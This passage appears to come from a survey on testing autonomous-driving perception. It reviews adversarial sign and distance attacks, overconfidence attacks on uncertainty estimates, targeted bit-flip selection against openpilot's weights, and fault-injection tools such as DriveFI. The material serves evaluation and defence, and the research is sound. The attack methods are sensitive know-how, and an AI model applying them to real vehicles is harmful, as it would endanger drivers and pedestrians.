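Researchers had tested altered signs mainly on research models until Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried them on four popular cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the 2025 NDSS security conference, reports the results without revealing which car was which. The researchers chose RP2 and two later methods, SIB and FTE, because all three had hidden physical signs from models they weren't designed on. The code was not public, so the researchers rebuilt the methods and developed each attack on two substitute detectors.

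The researchers then drove the cars at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, past altered stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. An attack succeeded if the car did not show the driver the sign when it should have. One car recognised both kinds of sign and the others recognised only one, which gave 30 combinations of attack, substitute detector, car and sign.

In 28 of the 30 cases, the attack failed in all three runs. In the other two, it succeeded in all three runs, both times hiding the stop sign from the same car. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers reported against unfamiliar models. FTE had the highest reported rate, 89.8%, but it failed against every car.

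Part of the explanation may be that many cars store the signs they detect. Wang and colleagues showed each parked car an unaltered sign for as little as one second, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. An attack meant to hide a sign from such a car has to work the whole time the sign is in view, because the car can store the sign after one brief detection.

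Suppose a sign is in view for m periods, each long enough for the car to store it, and an attack hides it in each period independently with probability x. The attack hides the sign throughout with probability xᵐ, which is about 3% when x = 0.5 and m = 5. An attack that makes a false sign appear has to succeed in only one period, so with the same x and m its probability of success is 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ, or about 97%.

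Wang and colleagues applied similar formulas to research models to which the attacker had full access. RP2 hid a stop sign in 57% of images on average, but its estimated chance of hiding the sign from a car with such a memory was 6.6%. The corresponding figures were 48% and 5.2% for FTE, and 87% and 45% for SIB. These estimates may be too low, because the formulas multiply the probabilities as if the periods were independent. A pattern that fools a network at 15 metres is probably more likely than usual to fool it at 14.

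Memory also cannot explain all of the results. The one car that did not remember signs resisted every attack, and the car that missed the stop signs had this memory. Other differences between the cars, such as their networks or training data, must also have mattered, but Wang and colleagues had no access to these.

The tests were also easier for the cars than ordinary driving. At 5 mph, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres before a sign, compared with less than four seconds at 30 mph, which gives it far more chances to detect the sign. All the tests took place on sunny afternoons. Three runs could also miss an attack that works only sometimes, since one that succeeds 30% of the time would fail in all three about a third of the time. The results are good evidence that these attacks do not work on most cars, but weaker evidence that any one car is safe from them.

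The same memory could make a car more vulnerable to false signs. Wang and colleagues estimated that SIB's false-sign attack would succeed 64% of the time against a car with memory, even if the attacker had no access to its network. They based this estimate on research models because they tested only hiding attacks on the cars. If the estimate is right, a car could store a sign after one wrong detection and keep it even though every later image shows an empty roadside.

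### Distance errors and the cost of defences

Attacks can also distort measurements, as well as labels. Chen and colleagues tested the network that openpilot, an open-source driver assistance system, uses to estimate the distance to the car ahead. They altered the part of each recorded video frame that showed that car. For cars within 20 metres, random noise caused an average error of 0.3 metres, the fast gradient sign method caused 18 metres, and Auto-PGD, a stronger method that takes many small steps, caused 34 metres. An error of 34 metres would make a car 15 metres ahead appear to be 49 metres away, and a planner that relied on this estimate would have no reason to brake.

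Beyond 20 metres, the average error under Auto-PGD was between 8 and 9 metres. Chen and colleagues suggest that nearby cars are easier to attack because they fill more of the image, which gives the attacker more pixels to change. If so, the attack is most effective when the system has the least time to correct the error. But these tests used recorded video, so they don't show whether openpilot would have crashed or whether later images would have corrected the estimate in time.

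Chen and colleagues also tried several defences. The table shows the average error within 20 metres under Auto-PGD, along with a drawback of each defence.

| Defence | Average error | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5 m | |
| Blurring the image slightly | 25.6 m | Most of the error remains |
| Randomly resizing and padding the image | 5.0 m | Cars 60 to 80 m away appear about 21 m too close |
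| Training on a mixture of attacks | 5.8 m | Distant cars appeared 43 m too close in one test |
| Rebuilding the image with a generative model | 5.0 m | Takes 1 to 2 seconds per image |

Rebuilding each image is too slow a defence for driving, because a car at 60 mph travels 27 to 54 metres in the time it takes to rebuild one. Random resizing makes distant cars look much closer than they are, which could cause the needless braking that Tesla drivers complained about. Training on a mixture of attacks looks more practical because it adds no delay on the road. The network trained this way made its 43-metre error only with random noise, and its average error at the same distance was below 1.5 metres under the other three kinds of attack. The 43-metre error could be an anomaly, but a developer would need to explain it before using the network in a car.

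Training a detector on a single attack sometimes made it more vulnerable to another. Chen and colleagues trained YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, on stop signs altered with RP2, then tested it with a different attack, the fast gradient sign method. Its accuracy score was 41%, compared with 73% without this training. A defence that passes a test against one attack may offer no protection against another.

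The stop-sign tests also show that developers who run only one attack might wrongly conclude that a detector is robust. Random noise reduced the detector's accuracy to 70%, but Auto-PGD, which had caused the largest distance errors, left it at 95%. A well-run search for harmful changes should reduce accuracy at least as much as random noise within the same limits, so either Auto-PGD was poorly suited to this detector or the two tests allowed changes of different sizes.

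### Attacks on a complete driving system

A wrong distance or a missed sign may do no harm if the rest of the system compensates for it. *AD2* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured how attacks affect the driving itself. It tested two end-to-end systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the CARLA simulator. The tests were *closed-loop*, meaning that each system's actions changed what it sensed next. The attacker could not query either system and could change only the camera images, while the other sensors worked normally.

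Sahu and colleagues simulated three kinds of attack. The first blurred the images, as sound waves can do by disturbing a camera's stabiliser. The second added coloured strips like those that electromagnetic interference can cause. The third made small changes to pixels to add "ghost objects" to the digital images, rather than projecting phantoms onto a real surface.

The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each violation. Hitting another vehicle, for example, multiplies the score by 0.6, and running a red light by 0.7. The table shows the scores when the attack blurred some or all of the images.

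| Images blurred | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
| One in 11 | 36 | 70 |
| One in 4 | 18 | 26.1 |
| All | 0.1 | 1.5 |

The simulator produced 20 images a second, so blurring one in 11 affected fewer than two a second. Transfuser still lost 64 points, despite having other sensors. Sahu and colleagues attribute Interfuser's smaller losses overall to a safety controller that restricts its actions. But even without an attack, Interfuser's caution made it drive slowly and stop unnecessarily, and it ran out of time after 74% of the route.

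The other two attacks gave erratic results. Severe interference in every image stopped Transfuser after about three metres, but it still got a perfect score when the same interference affected only every fourth image. Interfuser scored 100 in three of its nine interference tests, well above its score without an attack. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on whether the distortion covers something important at a critical moment.

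Chance probably explains much of the variation too. All the tests used a single 1.1-kilometre route, and many scores are exact products of the penalties, which suggests one run per setting. There is strong evidence that constant blur is disastrous, since both systems failed almost completely. Smaller differences between attacks, or between the two systems, could disappear in repeated runs.

Sahu and colleagues also built a detector, called AD2, that looks for inconsistencies between three overlapping cameras and between successive images. It classified all 4,450 test examples correctly as normal or as one of the three attacks, in 0.16 milliseconds each. However, they had trained it on examples of the same three attacks, so the perfect score shows only that it can recognise those attacks on a new route. The tests did not include an unfamiliar attack or an attacker who knew about the detector.

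A method that was not trained on examples of attacks better shows how hard unfamiliar attacks are to detect. It judged images only by how unusual they were, and it detected all of the blurred images but none of those with ghost objects. It also flagged nearly all of the normal images as interference. Runtime monitors that rely on out-of-distribution scores could miss dangerous images too, because an image can score as normal and still make a system drive badly.

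### Making a wrong answer look certain

The attacks described so far are designed to cause errors, but as a side effect they can also change the uncertainty estimate, which sometimes reveals the attack. In the earlier openpilot lane test, the misleading patch lowered the system's confidence in both lane lines, and a planner that responded properly to the lower confidence stayed in its lane. An attacker who knows about such a defence can search for a change that causes an error while keeping the estimated uncertainty low.

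*Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) describes how one group of researchers used Monte Carlo dropout to detect altered photographs. The method caught 96% of them, with false alarms on 1% of normal images. Another group then designed an attack that caused an error while also reducing the variance between passes. This attack evaded the same defence 98% of the time, although it needed unusually large changes to the images.

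Ledda and colleagues went further by attacking only the uncertainty estimate, whether or not the answer was right. If U is the estimated uncertainty and δ the change to the image, an *overconfidence attack* looks for

the δ that minimises U(x + δ), with no pixel changing by more than ε

An attack that lowers a network's reported uncertainty is a threat even if it does not change the network's answer. The network might misclassify a horse as a cyclist but report high uncertainty, in which case a planner could slow down. After the attack, the network makes the same mistake but reports low uncertainty, so the planner gets no warning.

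Ledda and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on a mixture of familiar photographs and photographs from other classes. Without an attack, the uncertainty estimates helped filter out the unfamiliar photographs. When the researchers altered the unfamiliar photographs strongly enough, filtering by uncertainty rejected the familiar ones first. The alterations changed brightness by at most 8 of 256 levels.

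Deep ensembles were the least robust method, and dropout tended to be the most robust. In the earlier driving simulations, a five-network ensemble predicted crashes with far fewer false alarms than dropout. The best method for predicting natural failures may therefore be a poor choice against an attacker. Ledda and colleagues also used five networks and suggest that a larger ensemble might be more robust.

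One attack targeted a network that assigns a class to every pixel in an image. The change that most effectively lowered the network's uncertainty made it label the whole image as one class, usually "background". The equivalent on the road would be a system that labels the scene as empty, with low uncertainty everywhere.

These experiments used ordinary photographs rather than road scenes, and the attacker had full access to the networks. They show that a low uncertainty estimate does not prove that an image is safe to trust, but they do not show how easily someone could attack a car this way. Ledda and colleagues also describe, but did not test, an *underconfidence attack*, which raises uncertainty so that people or software ignore correct answers. In a car, this could cause needless braking.

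### Learning from attacks

Developers can use altered images to improve a network as well as to test it. Unal, Catak and colleagues (2022), in *Towards robust autonomous driving systems through adversarial test set generation*, searched for altered driving data that made a network highly uncertain, then retrained it on that data. They report that its accuracy improved by more than 12% and its uncertainty fell noticeably.

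The lower uncertainty is an improvement only if it matches the gain in accuracy, since a network that has become overconfident would also report less uncertainty. The search is also limited to inputs that make the network uncertain, and a planner could already respond to those. To find false confidence, testers have to look for inputs on which the network is wrong and its uncertainty is low.

ObsNet, which Besnier, Bursuc and colleagues introduced in 2021, is a network that learns to predict where another network is wrong. The other network labels every pixel of a road scene, and ObsNet takes both its internal calculations and its labels as input. A well-trained network makes few mistakes on its training images, so ObsNet has few errors to learn from. The researchers therefore attacked small regions of these images to create more errors, as a substitute for unfamiliar objects on the road.

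ObsNet does not rely on the first network's confidence, so it can in principle flag errors that network made with high confidence. Whether it does so on the road depends on how closely the artificial errors resemble natural ones. A mattress on a motorway may affect a network's internal calculations quite differently from a patch of altered pixels, so developers would have to test ObsNet on real unfamiliar objects as well as new attacks.

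### Small perception errors that cause crashes

An attack can also begin after perception has finished. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) changed the list of objects that the planner received, rather than the images. They could move, rotate or temporarily remove a vehicle. They looked for errors that made the planner break a driving rule, such as the rule against collisions, but barely lowered the score on standard perception tests.

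The search began by removing one vehicle from the planner's view for the whole simulation. If this caused a crash, the search shortened the removal to find the briefest period that still caused one. It then made small random changes, such as restoring the vehicle for part of that period with a slight position error. It kept a change only if the perception score rose and the planner still failed.

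Sadeghi and colleagues tested two planners in five simulated situations, including overtaking a parked vehicle and turning across oncoming traffic, and found such errors in both. To make the test realistic, they had first adjusted the system to cope with the typical errors of BEVFusion, a camera and lidar detector, so the failures were not just a result of giving the planner imperfect data for the first time.

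A high perception score can hide a serious error. Suppose ten cars are in view for 20 seconds and the detector misses one of them for 1.5 seconds. It has still detected 99.25% of what it should have. The gap may cause a crash if it comes while the planner is deciding whether to turn across that car's path, but the percentage would be the same if the missing car were parked on the other side of the road. Sadeghi and colleagues tried a score that penalises long gaps more heavily, but it does not measure whether a gap comes at a dangerous moment.

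The harmful errors were isolated, meaning that similar errors often did no harm. Random testing could easily miss them, so a directed search is useful. But a combination of errors that becomes harmless after a slight change is also less likely to occur by chance on the road. The method applies only to systems with a separate planner, and the tests included cars but no pedestrians or cyclists.

### If real attackers are rare

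One objection is that few people will ever attack a car in these ways. None of the crashes and recalls discussed earlier involved an attacker. Someone who wanted cars to miss a stop sign could remove it, which would also work on human drivers and require no knowledge of neural networks. The attack methods that Wang and colleagues tried mostly failed on real cars, even when the team followed the published designs closely.

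A worst-case search also measures a safety margin, which is useful even if nobody attacks the system. In the linear example, shifting each pixel by 0.005 in the worst direction is enough to bring the probability of "cyclist" to 0.50. A developer can compare this margin between two versions of a network or between day and night images. Accuracy on ordinary test images does not reveal the margin, because two networks can classify the same images correctly with very different margins.

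Failures can still be unlikely when the margin is small. In the same example, random shifts would typically have to be about 0.5 per pixel, a hundred times larger, to move the score as far. Sensor noise is therefore very unlikely to cause the error that the search found. Fog, glare and dirt fall somewhere between random noise and adversarial changes. They change many pixels together, but nobody has chosen the changes to mislead the network.

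The margin's usefulness for safety therefore depends on which changes the tester allows. A limit on pixel values is easy to calculate but hard to relate to anything on a road. The length of time for which a detector can lose a car before the planner crashes is easier to use, because developers can compare it with how long their detector loses cars in recorded driving. A planner that fails after a gap of 1.5 seconds is a serious problem even without an attacker if the detector regularly loses cars for two seconds, but the failure is much less urgent if gaps longer than half a second almost never occur. Recorded data may not fully predict how a car behaves on the road, however.

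## What does fault injection reveal?

Fault injection, the deliberate disruption of a car's hardware, software or sensor data, shows that driving systems tolerate most brief, isolated faults, but a few can cause a crash if they affect a particular value at a particular moment. Most of the studies below count crashes and near misses without measuring whether the system detected the fault, so they are better evidence of how robust a system is than of whether it recognises its own errors.

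### Fault, error and failure

Engineers describe a breakdown as a chain. A *fault* is the underlying defect or disturbance, an *error* is the wrong value it produces inside the system, and a *failure* is the wrong behaviour that results. Suppose radiation flips a bit in a car's memory, changing the stored distance to the vehicle ahead from 10 metres to 20. The flipped bit is the fault, and the wrong distance is the error. If the car then brakes too late, that is a failure. If a new measurement replaces the wrong distance before the planner reads it, the chain stops early, which engineers call *masking*.

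A failure in one part of the system is a fault for the next part. When perception fails to report a pedestrian, even a planner that works perfectly receives a faulty list of objects.

Faults also differ in how long they last. A permanent fault lasts until someone repairs it, and Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, give the example of a processor damaged by overheating. A bit flip from electromagnetic interference is transient, and a lidar connection that fails only at certain temperatures is intermittent.

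Testers can inject a fault at several places along the chain.

| Place | What testers change | What it represents in a real car |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | Blank, freeze or distort a camera or lidar frame | A dirty lens, a damaged image sensor or a loose cable |
| Timing | Delay or drop messages | An overloaded processor or a slow data connection |
| Memory and processor | Flip bits in stored weights or in the result of a calculation | Radiation, low voltage or failing hardware |
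| Software variables | Overwrite a value that one module passes to another | A software bug, or a hardware error that has spread |
| Perception output | Remove, add or move an object in the list sent to the planner | Any earlier fault, including a network's own mistake |

Injecting a fault near its physical source tests every later stage, including any checks, but the result may apply only to that hardware. Changing the perception output covers many causes, since a dirty lens and a poorly trained network can both make a pedestrian disappear from the list of detected objects. But it doesn't test whether either cause would have that effect.

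The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) describes two early fault injection tools for driving systems. AVFI used software to imitate hardware errors in the sensors, processors and memory. Kayotee added the ability to flip bits directly in the processors and a closed-loop simulation in which testers could follow an error from one module to the next. The same research group then developed DriveFI, which searches for the most dangerous faults.

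### What one flipped bit can do

Computers often store a number in 32 bits, with one for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the fraction. Its value is

(−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × (1 + fraction)

For 0.5, the sign and fraction are zero and the exponent is 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the first exponent bit gives 11111110, or 254, so the number becomes 2^127, about 1.7 × 10^38. Flipping the last fraction bit changes the number by only 2^−24, about 6 × 10^−8.

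Of the 32 possible single-bit flips in 0.5, stored as a 32-bit floating-point number, only flipping the highest exponent bit makes the value enormous. Six others shrink it to a quarter or less, one doubles it, one makes it negative, and the 23 flips in the fraction raise it by at most 50%. A range check easily catches an enormous distance or speed, but a plausible wrong value is harder to catch. For example, flipping one exponent bit turns 10 metres into 20, which a range check would accept because vehicles are often 20 metres ahead.

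Engineers call a wrong output that triggers no warning *silent data corruption*. It is the hardware equivalent of false confidence, because the planner receives a wrong value that looks normal. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) measured how often this occurred in DriveAV, NVIDIA's driving system. They ran 2,400 simulated drives and injected one fault into each by flipping one or two bits in the result of a random instruction on the graphics processor.

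About 1.9% of these faults silently changed the final throttle, brake or steering commands, 7.35% made the software crash or hang, and the remaining 91% or so did neither. None of the silent errors put the car in danger. This doesn't prove that such faults are harmless, because with no hazards in 2,400 runs, the true hazard rate could still be as high as about 1 in 800.

Crashes and hangs are easier to detect than wrong values because other software can check whether a program is still responding. Baidu's Apollo has a module that monitors the others and alerts a "guardian" module, which selects a response to prevent an accident. A module that keeps sending plausible but wrong values on time could pass such a check. Jha and colleagues expected backup systems to handle the crashes and hangs in DriveAV, but they don't report testing any.

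### Why random injection wastes most of its runs

Random faults seldom cause a crash because a driving system constantly replaces and smooths its data. A wrong position may last only until the next sensor reading, and tracking compares each reading with earlier ones. The controller also limits sudden changes in steering and speed. In the DriveAV tests, some objects kept the wrong label for up to eight frames, or about a second, without affecting the commands to the car.

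Even an error that reaches the brakes or throttle may do no harm on an empty road. Jha and colleagues injected faults into software variables in DriveAV and Apollo. They found no hazards from single random faults, but some faults that lasted for many frames did cause hazards. In one Apollo run, they forced the throttle to its maximum for 30 frames in a row, and the car had too little time to compensate by braking.

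There are also far too many possible faults to test one by one. By one estimate, there are over 53 billion ways to flip two bits in the network of a production driver assistance system. A tester who picks from these at random will spend nearly every run on a fault that changes almost nothing, or on one that occurs when the car has plenty of room.

### How DriveFI searches for dangerous faults

DriveFI predicts which faults will be dangerous before simulating them. It starts with 41 fault types, such as full throttle, a doubled lane width or an obstacle that disappears. Each test scenario in Apollo has 2,400 frames, and any fault type can be injected in any frame, so each scenario has 98,400 candidate faults. At nine minutes each, simulating them all would take 615 days.

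DriveFI first runs the scenario without faults and records the system's variables in every frame. It then uses a *Bayesian network*, a set of variables joined by arrows, where each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that point to it. The arrows follow the flow of data through the driving software, for example from the planner's output to the throttle command to the car's speed. Jha and colleagues trained the network on normal runs and on runs with random faults to predict how a wrong value in one frame affects the car's motion in the next.

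For each candidate, DriveFI asks a counterfactual question: would this moment, which was safe, have become dangerous if this one value had been wrong? It measures safety as

δ = d_safe − d_stop

where d_safe is how far the car can travel before hitting something and d_stop is the distance it needs to stop. A fault is critical if δ is above zero without the fault and at or below zero with it.

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s², so it needs 22.5 metres to stop. If a pedestrian is 23.5 metres ahead, δ is 1 metre. A throttle fault that adds 0.5 m/s to the car's speed increases the stopping distance to 24 metres, so δ falls to −0.5 metres. If the pedestrian were 40 metres away, the same fault would leave δ at 16 metres, so DriveFI would not simulate it.

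The network has to treat an injected value differently from an observed one. In normal driving, a high throttle is evidence that the road ahead is clear, because the planner rarely accelerates towards an obstacle, but a throttle forced open by a fault is not. Jha explains in *Design and Assessment of Safe Autonomous Vehicles* that a fault affects only what comes after it in the software, so DriveFI cuts the arrows that lead into the faulty variable and keeps those that lead out.

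DriveFI identified 561 critical faults across three scenarios in less than four hours. Jha and colleagues simulated all of them in about 54 more hours, and 460 (82%) caused a hazard, meaning that the car came within 1 metre of an obstacle ahead or left its lane. The hazards came from only 68 of the 7,200 frames, typically when the system had just detected a pedestrian or started to brake, or when the car was in a bend with no vehicle ahead to follow.

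DriveFI was about 760 times faster than testing every fault, not including the time needed to train the network. Jha and colleagues report a figure of 3,690, which compares four hours of prediction with 615 days of simulation. Adding the 54 hours of simulation that DriveFI also needed reduces the advantage to about 250 times. But the 615 days cover only one scenario, while the 561 faults came from three, so the advantage triples to about 760 times.

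The same figures show why random testing found nothing. If the 460 confirmed hazards were the only ones among the 295,200 candidates, a tester picking at random would find one about every 640 runs, or every four days. The researchers did not systematically simulate the faults that DriveFI classified as safe, so it may have missed some hazards. The 82% figure measures how often its warnings were right, but not what share of the dangerous faults it found.

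The most common critical faults affected the throttle command (24%), the input to the controller (18%) and the obstacle label produced from the combined sensor data (15%). DriveFI never selected faults in the label from the camera alone, presumably because other sensors could correct it. DriveAV also handled longer faults that removed obstacles better than Apollo did. It has a separate network that detects drivable space, so it can still detect that the path is blocked when an object is missing from the obstacle list.

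### Flipping chosen bits

Jha and colleagues assumed that error-correcting codes protect the car's memory, so they didn't flip bits in stored network weights. *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens if that protection fails. A corrupted weight can do more harm than a wrong sensor value because the network uses it in every frame.

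The researchers looked for pairs of bit flips that would most distort the path predicted by openpilot's network. They estimated each weight's importance by squaring the product of the weight and its gradient, and kept the 100 highest-scoring weights. They then flipped individual bits in these weights, selected the flip that shifted the path most in the chosen direction, and repeated the search for the second bit. In the simulator, they introduced the damaged weights when an error would be most dangerous, such as when the car was close behind another vehicle and gaining on it.

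Without any fault, the car left its lane in 1% of runs. Flipping two random bits at random times did not change that rate and caused no collisions. Flipping deliberately chosen bits at random times made the car leave its lane in 68% of runs. When the time was also chosen, the car left its lane in 76% of runs, 24.5% of runs ended in a forward collision, and 61% ended in a side collision. The choice of bits mattered more than the timing, although the random times were all drawn from a period when the cars were already moving fast and close together.

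Radiation is very unlikely to hit one of these pairs, so the result is more relevant to an attacker who can choose which bits to flip. Zhao and colleagues flipped two bits because the usual error-correcting code for memory can correct only one. But that code can detect two flips in the same block and correct two flips in separate blocks. A car that responded to the code's warning could stop using the damaged network. The experiment therefore shows how bad an uncorrected fault can be if the car takes no action, but it doesn't measure how often a protected car would fail this way.

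### Injecting false perceptions

Nascimento and colleagues changed the perception output directly. They use the term *hallucination* for a false perception that the rest of the system treats as real. Their experiment therefore tests the effects of false confidence.

In their simulation, a car has to cross a one-way street without traffic lights. Five vehicles with right of way approach from the left at up to 54 km/h, and the car looks for a safe gap between them. The researchers ran 18,356 simulations, 8,695 without hallucinations and 9,661 with one of six kinds of hallucination. An odds ratio of 2 in the table means the odds of a collision were twice those in the runs without hallucinations. The last column gives the range of values consistent with the data at 95% confidence.

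| Hallucination | What the planner receives | Odds ratio | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | One vehicle is missing | 5.20 | 3.91–6.88 |
| Blind region | Every vehicle in part of the view is missing | 4.92 | 3.69–6.54 |
| Angular drift | Vehicles appear rotated from their true positions | 2.52 | 1.94–3.27 |
| Phantom | A vehicle that does not exist | 2.23 | 1.53–3.17 |
| Latency | Positions are out of date | 1.81 | 1.11–2.81 |
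| Linear drift | Distances are too long or too short | 1.46 | 0.68–2.74 |

Only about 1% of the runs without hallucinations ended in a collision, so an odds ratio of 5 means about five collisions per 100 runs instead of one. The result for linear drift is inconclusive because its range includes an odds ratio of 1, which would mean no effect. It also comes from only about 500 runs, compared with about 4,000 for angular drift.

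Effects varied widely around the average within each kind of fault. Hiding the first vehicle or inserting a phantom in its place raised the odds of a collision sixfold, while doing the same with the third vehicle reduced them to about a quarter. A drift of 25 degrees to the right raised the odds sevenfold, but drifts to the left had no clear effect. A delay of 0.29 seconds had no clear effect, but one of 0.58 seconds, in which a vehicle at 54 km/h moves 8.7 metres, tripled the odds. Many of these differences depend on the direction and spacing of traffic at this one junction, so the ranking could change at another.

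The table probably understates the danger of a hallucination that actually occurs. In half of the runs with hallucinations switched on, a random draw at the start decided whether there would be a hallucination for the whole run. The probability of a hallucination was 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% or 50%, so on average 18% of these runs had one. Across all runs, the collision odds were not clearly different from normal at probabilities of 1% and 5%, but were 8.5 times as high at 50%.

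Nascimento and colleagues also report that hallucinations reduced the average minimum distance to other vehicles by 1.6 metres, from 8.6 to 7.0. This result is doubtful. In the half of the runs with a single draw, the average reduction was 1.73 metres. If only 18% of those runs contained a hallucination and the others were normal, the affected runs would have to have come about 9.5 metres closer on average, which is more than the entire original distance. Something else must have differed between the two sets of runs. The collision odds don't have this problem, since they were close to normal when hallucinations were rare. They recommend that future studies report how many faults actually occurred.

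The simulation used simple perception and control software, with no modern network and no planner that could respond to uncertainty. It shows how false perceptions can cause a crash when no component checks them, but not how often a commercial car would produce such perceptions or fail to detect them.

### Real hardware in a simulated world

Simulation on a desktop computer may miss problems that appear on the smaller computer in a car, such as a calculation that finishes too late. In *hardware-in-the-loop* testing, the driving software runs on the car's type of computer, while a simulator supplies the sensor data and responds to the software's commands. Yuan and Kurdahi (2026) used this method in *FaultGene* to test two driving systems on NVIDIA Jetson computers. One had separate perception, planning and control modules. The other was PilotNet, a simple end-to-end network that turns camera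 images into steering commands.

FaultGene is a language model trained to write fault-injection tests. Given a driving scenario and a description of a fault, it writes a version of the scenario meant to reproduce the fault's effects. Yuan and Kurdahi compared these tests with ones that engineers had built by hand. The table shows how often each system succeeded when 1% or 10% of the camera frames were missing.

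| System and manoeuvre | Hand-built, 1% | Hand-built, 10% | Generated, 1% | Generated, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, following a vehicle | 99.6% | 94.2% | 97.9% | 92.4% |
| Modular, sharp turn | 100% | 88.8% | 99.6% | 86.2% |
| Modular, overtaking | 97.1% | 54.6% | 94.8% | 62.3% |
| End-to-end, keeping its lane | 100% | 90.3% | 100% | 88.5% |
| End-to-end, sharp turn | 98.4% | 84.6% | 99.2% | 82.6% |

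Overtaking was the most fragile manoeuvre. In the hand-built tests, its success rate fell from 97.1% to 87.5% when 2% of frames were missing, to 73.8% at 5%, and to 54.6% at 10%. The cameras produced ten frames a second, so even the 10% setting removed only one frame per second on average. Yuan and Kurdahi attribute the large effect to the fact that the car needs consistent, up-to-date images while it passes another vehicle.

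The generated tests ranked the manoeuvres in the same order as the hand-built tests but made overtaking look nearly 8 percentage points safer at the worst setting. They could help developers find weak points quickly, but could not replace hand-built tests for measuring how often the car fails.

Yuan and Kurdahi also flipped bits in the modular system's perception, planning and control software. Faults in perception generally did the least damage and faults in control the most. This agrees with DriveFI's results, in which the throttle and the input to the controller were the most common weak points. A perception error may disappear when the next image arrives, while a control error acts on the car directly.

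FaultGene's main benefit is speed. Yuan and Kurdahi estimate that it cuts the time to prepare tests for each fault type from 12 hours to 10 minutes. The estimate excludes building the training set, which required hand-built tests for comparison. About 89% of the programs FaultGene generated ran successfully on the modular system, compared with 55% for a language model without this training.

The test set contained only 200 combinations of scenario and fault. None were in the training data, but they covered only a few manoeuvres. Good results on new combinations of familiar manoeuvres and faults don't show that FaultGene could write a useful test for a busy junction or a new kind of fault. PilotNet is also far simpler than a modern end-to-end system, and FaultGene was not trained to look for timing problems, even though finding them is a major reason to test on real hardware.

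### Testing whether the system detects the fault

The success rates for missing frames don't show whether the system detected the gaps. A system could easily detect them from the images' timestamps and then not overtake. Developers would need to change how the system responds if it detected the gaps and overtook anyway, but they would need to improve the monitor first if it didn't detect them.

Fault injection works well for testing a monitor because the tester knows exactly what went wrong and when. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes each fault by its type, trigger, duration, severity and the hazard it should cause. The framework injects wrong high-level commands, such as an order to skip a checkpoint or enter a restricted area. It evaluates whether a runtime monitor detects the problem while the car can still recover, how often the monitor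 rejects valid commands, and when the fallback cannot restore the mission.

Testers could apply the same approach to a sensor. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s and its camera freezes just before a stopped vehicle would have appeared 60 metres ahead. Braking at 7 m/s² takes about 29 metres, which leaves 31 metres, or 1.6 seconds, to detect the freeze and start braking. If the camera produces ten images a second, a monitor that raises an alarm after five identical images takes about half a second. A monitor that needs 20 takes two seconds, which is too late, but a simple count of detected faults would still include this one.

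Injected delays test whether the monitor can detect old data. If the lidar records when it took each measurement, the system can tell that the data are old. If the software instead records when the data arrived, old measurements look new, and the system has to detect the delay another way, such as by comparing the lidar's positions for moving vehicles with the radar's.

Testers can also rotate a camera's measurements slightly. For an object 50 metres away, a 1-degree error shifts the measured position sideways by about 0.9 metres, and a 5-degree error shifts it by 4.4 metres, more than the width of a typical lane. Comparing the measurements with lidar data should easily reveal the larger error, but the smaller one may look like ordinary measurement noise, even though it could place a parked car partly in the wrong lane.

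Testers should vary the size of each fault. Very small errors usually do no harm and very large ones are easy to detect, so the most dangerous are likely to be in between. Jha and colleagues limited some of their injected errors to half or double the true value because the system might have detected larger ones. As a result, their experiment did not test how large an error must be before the system detects it.

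Recording alarms helps testers interpret each run. A safe run without an alarm may mean that the system masked the error, or only that the road was empty. A crash after an alarm points to a late warning or a poor fallback, while a crash without one is evidence of false confidence. Testers also need runs without faults to check for false alarms, because a monitor that always raises an alarm would detect every fault.

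The fallback needs its own test with the fault still present. A car that has lost its front camera may plan to pull over, but may need that camera to find the edge of the road. A test that recreated the Cruise crash but ended when the car began to pull over would have missed the car dragging the pedestrian.

### When the fault model is wrong

The main weakness of fault injection is that its results depend on how closely the injected faults resemble real ones. Some vehicle safety standards call for fault injection, but a car can handle many injected faults and still fail when a real fault takes a different form.

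A driving system that can handle losing 10% of its camera frames at scattered moments may crash the car if it loses the same number in a row. At ten frames a second, a camera produces 600 frames in a minute, so a 10% loss removes 60. If the losses are scattered, most gaps are short and the system can fill them from earlier images. If a loose cable causes all 60 losses in a row, the car has no camera images for six seconds, in which it travels 120 metres at 20 m/s.

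A test that injects one fault at a time would also miss faults that share a cause, such as cold weather that puts ice on a camera and weakens a lidar connection.

Even when an injected fault is realistic, developers can't judge the overall risk it poses unless they know how often it occurs. Suppose one fault causes a crash in 40% of cases but occurs once in 10 million hours of driving, while another causes a crash in only 0.1% of cases but occurs once in 1,000 hours. Over 100 million hours, the first would cause four crashes and the second 100. A developer who ranked the faults by how often they caused crashes in the simulator would fix the less important one first.

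Developers can make their tests more realistic by reproducing faults recorded in their own cars, including how long each lasted and what else failed at the time. But these records will contain few examples of the rarest faults, and they may leave out silent corruption altogether, because there is no alarm to trigger the car to save the data.

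## How are rare and unusual driving situations found and tested?

Developers find rare driving situations by searching recorded drives, altering ordinary images, generating new scenes, and automatically searching simulations for events that cause a crash. These methods have exposed many failures, but most record only a crash, a missed object or a bad path, so they rarely show whether the system was uncertain beforehand.

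### Objects, conditions and combinations

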